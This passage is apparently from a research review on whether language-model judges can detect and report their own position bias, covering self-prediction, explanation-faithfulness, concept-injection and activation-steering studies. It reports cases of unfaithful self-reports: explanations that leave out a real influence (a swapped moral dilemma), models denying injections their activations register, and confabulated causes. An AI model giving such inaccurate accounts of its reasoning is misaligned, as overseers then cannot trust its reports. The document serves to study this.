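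Song and colleagues asked each two-option question in both orders and averaged the answers to cancel out order bias. Researchers could use the same data to measure how strongly each model leaned towards one position, and then ask the models about that leaning.

To test whether models can report their own order bias, an experimenter could train one copy of a judge to favour the first slot and another copy to favour the second. The copies would have the same general knowledge and nearly the same view of what makes a good essay, so each could serve as a closely matched outside observer of the other. Both would see the same record of the two copies' verdicts, then predict how each copy's verdicts on new pairs would change if the order were swapped. If each copy predicted its own changes better than the other copy did, their trained biases would be almost the only difference that could explain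 it.

### Explanations from other models

Researchers can also judge an explanation by how well it helps someone else predict the model's decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations this way with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In a typical pair, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. A second model, the predictor, saw this decision and guessed what the first model would decide about a patient who differed in one or two respects. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it.

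They scored the explanations by how much of the possible improvement they delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 points needed to reach 100%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

The researchers then compared these explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations helped predictors more, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

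The outsiders here had less information about the model than those in Binder's experiment, though. They had given the same answer as the model to one question but had not learned from a record of its other decisions. Two doctors may both diagnose heart disease but rely on different symptoms, so one doctor's explanation would be a poor guide to the other's next diagnosis. An outsider who had studied the model's past decisions might write explanations as helpful as the model's own.

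Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, which showed that its explanation had left out an influence on its choice.

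### A tie in which nobody does well

A model's failure to outperform outside observers is informative only if there was something to report. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) studied sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a modest form of introspection because the temperature affects the sentence, which in turn affects the answer.

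Song and colleagues object with the analogy of taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then report a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

Their experiments with four GPT and Gemini models supported this objection. Models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked to write a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. When Song and colleagues compared models' reports about themselves with guesses by other models, no model did better than chance, and the model that had written the sentence had no advantage.

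This tie is weak evidence about order bias. The temperature setting takes effect after the model has computed the probabilities of possible next words, so the model's only evidence about it is the words that come out. Order affects the computation itself, so a trace of its influence could be available to the model. The models' reliance on a plausible but misleading clue, the style of the sentence, is more relevant, because a judge might rely on the similarity of two texts in the same way.

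### Explanations that keep up with changes in behaviour

Training a model to explain itself also changes the model. The training examples describe how it behaved beforehand, so a model that merely memorised them would report how it used to behave. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, June 2026) reported that this need not happen.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to explain how its answer would change if a hint were removed. The correct explanations used for training were fixed beforehand, based on the model's original behaviour. The researchers also penalized changes in its ordinary behaviour, but it still drifted slightly, making some of those explanations false. In those cases, the model's own explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time, more often than they matched its old behaviour.

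The researchers found the same pattern on two other tasks. When the model explained how its moral judgments depended on whether a story was told in the first or third person, its explanations matched the new behaviour in 82% of disagreements. When it explained how the user's stated role affected its refusals, they did so in 63%. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further and the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

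This evidence does not depend on a model predicting itself better than an outsider can. Binder and colleagues compare two predictors of one model, while Guo and colleagues compare two descriptions that a single model could give, one it was trained to give and one that nobody taught it. A model that only imitated its training examples would give the description it had been taught. The researchers also checked that the new behaviour had not simply become easier for any outside model to learn. But an outsider who had studied the new behaviour might still explain it as well as the model does.

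Another concern is that the model's behaviour may have changed to match its explanations, rather than the reverse. For example, learning to write "my answer would not change" may make a model less likely to follow a hint. A further experiment makes this unlikely to be the whole reason they match. Guo and colleagues trained the model to give particular answers to questions made of nonsense words, without any explanations of those answers. The model then explained how hints affected its answers with 90.5% accuracy, while a version without the nonsense training could predict them only at chance. Because this training changed the behaviour directly, the explanations must have changed to match it.

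Binder and colleagues had found a smaller effect of this kind. Training GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers changed its behaviour on some prompts. On those prompts, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The training examples did not have to describe the right model. Guo and colleagues replaced all of Qwen's examples with ones about Llama 3.1 8B, although the correct explanation was the same for both models in only 53% of cases. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Random mistakes did more damage in a related experiment, where the model could no longer explain either its old or its new behaviour well when 40% of the examples were randomly wrong. Guo and colleagues think the examples have to stay close enough to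 the model's current behaviour, but they report evidence against this from an experiment with different learning rates.

An experimenter could apply this to order bias by starting with a judge model that favours whichever of two texts comes first, and training it to report how swapping them affects its verdict. The experimenter would then train the judge on verdicts alone until it favoured the second text. If the judge began to report the new direction without any new examples of correct reports, it could not just be repeating the descriptions it had learned or the common belief that models favour first options.

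### Whether beating outsiders amounts to introspection

Song and colleagues' temperature study also proposes defining introspection as a model gaining information about its internal states through a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same or less computation. For order bias, the third party's obvious method is to run the judge again with the texts swapped. A judge that could report an order effect just as reliably by generating only a few extra words would have a good claim to introspection. It would have no clear advantage over the third party if it first had to run a second full comparison.

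Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argued in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) that an advantage over outside observers is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Everything a language model does depends on its internal states, so a report can depend on them without being about them. A model that classifies a film review as hostile uses its internal representation of the review, but nobody takes this as evidence of introspection.

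Singh and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the model must have an internal representation about another of its representations, such as one that marks an answer as a guess. Their example is a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a measurement of the model's internal state passes a threshold. The rule could be very accurate, and an outsider who saw only the prompt could not match it, but the rule would not be monitoring anything in their sense.

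By this standard, Binder's experiment meets the first condition but not the second. Llama has an advantage over GPT-4o because only Llama can run Llama's processes, but simulating an answer may use only the processes that normally produce it. Singh and colleagues also note, as Plunkett's group did, that the models with instilled weights may have been reporting stored knowledge about their preferences instead of observing their decisions.

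The objection applies to a strong notion of introspection. Singh and colleagues acknowledge other views, including one that people know their own minds through the same kind of inference they use to understand others. Someone who only wants a warning that order may have changed a verdict will care more about whether the warning is accurate than whether it comes from introspection in the strong sense. A judge might give such a warning whenever its internal preference between two texts is weak. The warning could be useful, and more accurate than an outsider's guess, without meeting the second condition.

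The distinction would start to matter when a weak preference occurs without a real order effect, or the reverse. Some pairs are so close that a judge's verdict varies at random, regardless of order. On other pairs, a judge may clearly prefer one text, then clearly prefer the other when the order is swapped. An experimenter could use repeated runs to separate the two kinds of pair, then ask the judge after a single run whether order affected its verdict. A judge that only detects weak preferences would wrongly report an order effect on the random pairs and miss the reversals.

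## Evidence from inside the model

A judge model can report an order effect from self-knowledge only if the effect leaves a trace inside the model and that trace influences the words of the report. Researchers can look for such traces in open-weight models. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. The activations in the last layer determine how likely the judge is to write "first" or "second".

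### Signs of an order effect before the verdict

*Will the Judge Flip?* used a linear probe, which scores each pair with a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict from a single order whether the verdict would flip when the order was swapped. The researchers trained the probe on activations recorded immediately before the verdict and ran the swapped order only to determine which pairs flipped. Even an accurate probe may be detecting a weak preference between the texts rather than position bias itself.

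In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying position itself by changing the activations of five reward models, which give answers numerical scores that developers use to train other models. To find the internal pattern for a feature, they averaged the activations for examples with the feature and subtracted the average for examples without it. The result is a direction, a particular combination of increases and decreases across the activations. They then removed the part of each activation that lay along this direction. If an activation had only two numbers, (3, 4), removing the direction (1, 0) would leave (0, 4).

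Removing an internal direction from the reward models reduced biases related to position, length and expressions of uncertainty. It worked less well for flattery of the user and for a preference for the writing style of particular models. Position bias therefore seems to have a fairly simple internal form in these reward models. But they produce only a score, so they can't report whether position affected it.

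### A direction for unfair scores

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that can answer such questions, but did not ask them any. The models acted as judges, scoring one answer at a time from 1 to 10. The paper tested seven biases, including the effects of an answer's supposed author, its length and other reviewers' opinions, but did not test position bias.

The researchers added cues to answers, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, without changing the answers' factual content. Negative cues lowered each of the seven judges' average scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points. In three open-weight judges, the researchers compared the activations with and without a cue in cases where the cue had clearly changed the score. This gave them a direction in activation space for each type of bias.

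Adding the direction to the activations for an unaltered answer reproduced the biased scoring. Subtracting it when a cue was present returned the score to near normal. A random direction of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect, and the direction for a different bias had roughly 40% to 50%. The directions therefore affect the scores and are partly specific to each bias.

Xu and colleagues also used the directions to predict when a negative cue would lower a score by at least one point. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen affected case above a randomly chosen unaffected one, where guessing gives 0.5. On three sets of questions not used in training, their detector reached 0.82, while a language model that read only the text reached 0.63. The detector had an advantage because it had learned from the judge's earlier scores and the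 language model had not.

It was much easier to detect whether a negative cue was present, with an AUC of about 0.97. This gap resembles the difference between "could bias" and "did change" in Abdi's anchoring experiment. A judge might have a clear internal sign that the prompt contains a biasing cue but a much weaker sign that the cue changed its score.

### Where an anchor takes effect

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to trace how an irrelevant number (the anchor) influences an answer. It compared a normal run with a corrupted one, then restored selected activations to see which ones brought back the original response. In the ten questions tested, activations at the anchor and related words mattered only before the middle layers.

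*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* tested four Qwen and Llama models on 100 questions, each with nine possible answers. The prompt began with an irrelevant number from a slot machine, which served as the anchor. A control prompt replaced the number with a row of Xs. The researchers ranked the connections between the model's components by how much they helped the anchor compete with the correct answer. To test the ranking, they kept the control run's activations in the top connections and used the anchored run's activations everywhere else.

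With a low anchor, the top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the difference between the two runs in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 41% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The most important connections started in the middle and later layers in Qwen and in earlier layers in Llama, so anchoring does not happen in the same place in all models. High and low anchors shared about two thirds of their top connections.

Further training can change which connections matter. The top 5% of connections from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B recovered only 29% of the low-anchor difference in the original model. A detector built for one version of a judge may therefore need rebuilding after an update.

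*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) removes parts of the prompt in every combination to measure how much the anchor contributes to each possible answer. This shows which part of the prompt matters, but not what happens inside the model. The method would be hard to adapt to order effects, because an experimenter can't remove order from a prompt.

None of these studies asked the models whether the anchor had affected them. They show how a number can influence an answer, but a model might be unable to report that influence.

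### Adding a concept and asking about it

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model's reports depend on its internal state. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern for the concept of bread. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. This prompt did not mention bread, so the model could not get the answer from it.

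To succeed, a model had to answer coherently, say that it noticed an injected thought, and name the right concept. The report of noticing had to come before any mention of the concept, because otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best among the models tested, all of which Anthropic has since superseded.

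The added patterns did not make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. But the model also made an error that resembles a false denial of bias. After Lindsey added the pattern for "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought, but the concept still influenced its wording, and it continued, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

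The explanation in the prompt also helped the model notice the injection. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed. A user who asks a judge about its verdict doesn't explain what to look for.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the planted verdicts used to test choice blindness. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the model's activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the transcript. A judge might recognise a planted verdict in the same way, but this would not show that it knew why it reached its real verdict.

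### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey's 20% counts only trials in which the model both noticed and named the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) measured the two abilities separately, testing 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent trials but named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time.

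Wrong guesses also came earlier in the reply than right ones. In another test, the researchers stopped adding the pattern before the model began its reply. Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the pattern was added in the later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who invent plausible explanations.

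A judge could make the same kind of mistake about order. It might correctly report that something other than quality influenced its verdict, but attribute the influence to the length of the texts because length is a plausible cause. Experimenters should therefore score whether the judge detects an influence separately from whether it identifies the right one.

Some of the reported detections may not be real. Even at a setting where the main effect was clear, Qwen answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often to the actual detection question, but the added patterns evidently made it more likely to agree with strange claims.

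Singh and colleagues tested whether models could tell an injection into their activations from an unusual prompt. In some trials, they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. They still could not reliably tell the two apart when offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer. The models' reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

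Models can also fail to report a signal that is present. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied that an injection had occurred, although its activations contained a clear sign of it. This sign weakened in the final layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

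*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a possible reason for such denials in Gemma 3 27B. Some internal features promote "No" as the default answer, and an injection can activate other features that suppress them. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training had apparently suppressed reports of injections that the model could detect. "Order did not matter" could be a similar default answer, but these experiments did not test that.

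### Why order may be harder to notice

If models notice injected concepts because those concepts are unusual, the same ability may not help them notice an ordinary position bias. Every comparison puts its texts in some order, and a judge that always favours the first text is in its normal state when it does so. Lindsey also cautions that injection puts models in an unnatural setting, so the 20% success rate is not an estimate of how often a judge could detect an order effect.

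A trace that researchers can read may also be unavailable to the model when it answers a question. Training a probe finds a combination of activations that predicts flips, but the model's later layers may never use that combination. Xu and colleagues changed a direction and observed a different score, which shows that the judge uses the direction for scoring, but not that it can use the direction to describe how it reached the score.

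Some information that seems internal to a model can be inferred from the text alone. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the input words before any layer has processed them. In one task with three possible labels, such a classifier reached 57% accuracy, compared with 48% for Gemma 3 27B. Researchers should likewise compare a detector of order effects with a classifier that sees only the two texts.

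### Checking reports with an internal detector

An internal detector could help to explain why a judge's reports are wrong. The experimenter would run many pairs repeatedly in both orders and train the detector on the activations before each verdict. On new pairs, it would need only one order and would ignore what the judge says about itself. Suppose the judge in the worked example, which flips on 90 of 200 pairs, gives these results:

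| | Says order mattered: 90 flipped pairs | Says order mattered: 110 other pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal detector | 72 (80%) | 22 (20%) | 60 points |
| Judge's own report | 9 (10%) | 11 (10%) | 0 points |

If the detector also did better than a classifier that saw only the texts, these results would suggest that the judge has internal information about order effects that is missing from its reports. The experimenter could then try other questions or further training to get the judge to report it. If the detector's gap were also zero, the judge might have no usable trace to report, although a different detector might still find one.

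This detector doesn't need a swap test on each new pair, but its training data comes from earlier swap tests, so random flips in that data could cause errors.

A more independent check would keep the order fixed and change the activations. The experimenter would find a direction that distinguishes the first slot from the second, remove it, and see whether the verdict changes. Removing random directions of the same size would show how often any disturbance changes a verdict. The check needs no swapped run and doesn't rely on the judge's words, but removing the direction might also erase information the judge needs to tell the texts apart.

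The experimenter could also strengthen the direction and then ask the judge what influenced its verdict. If the judge's reports depend on the trace, it should cite order more often as its position bias grows, but it should not cite decoys, such as text length, more often. If decoy reports did not increase, that would rule out the possibility that the change had only made the judge more likely to say yes.

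These tests require access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't run them on closed models unless the developer gives them access. The detector would also need testing on each new task and layout, since position bias can change with both.
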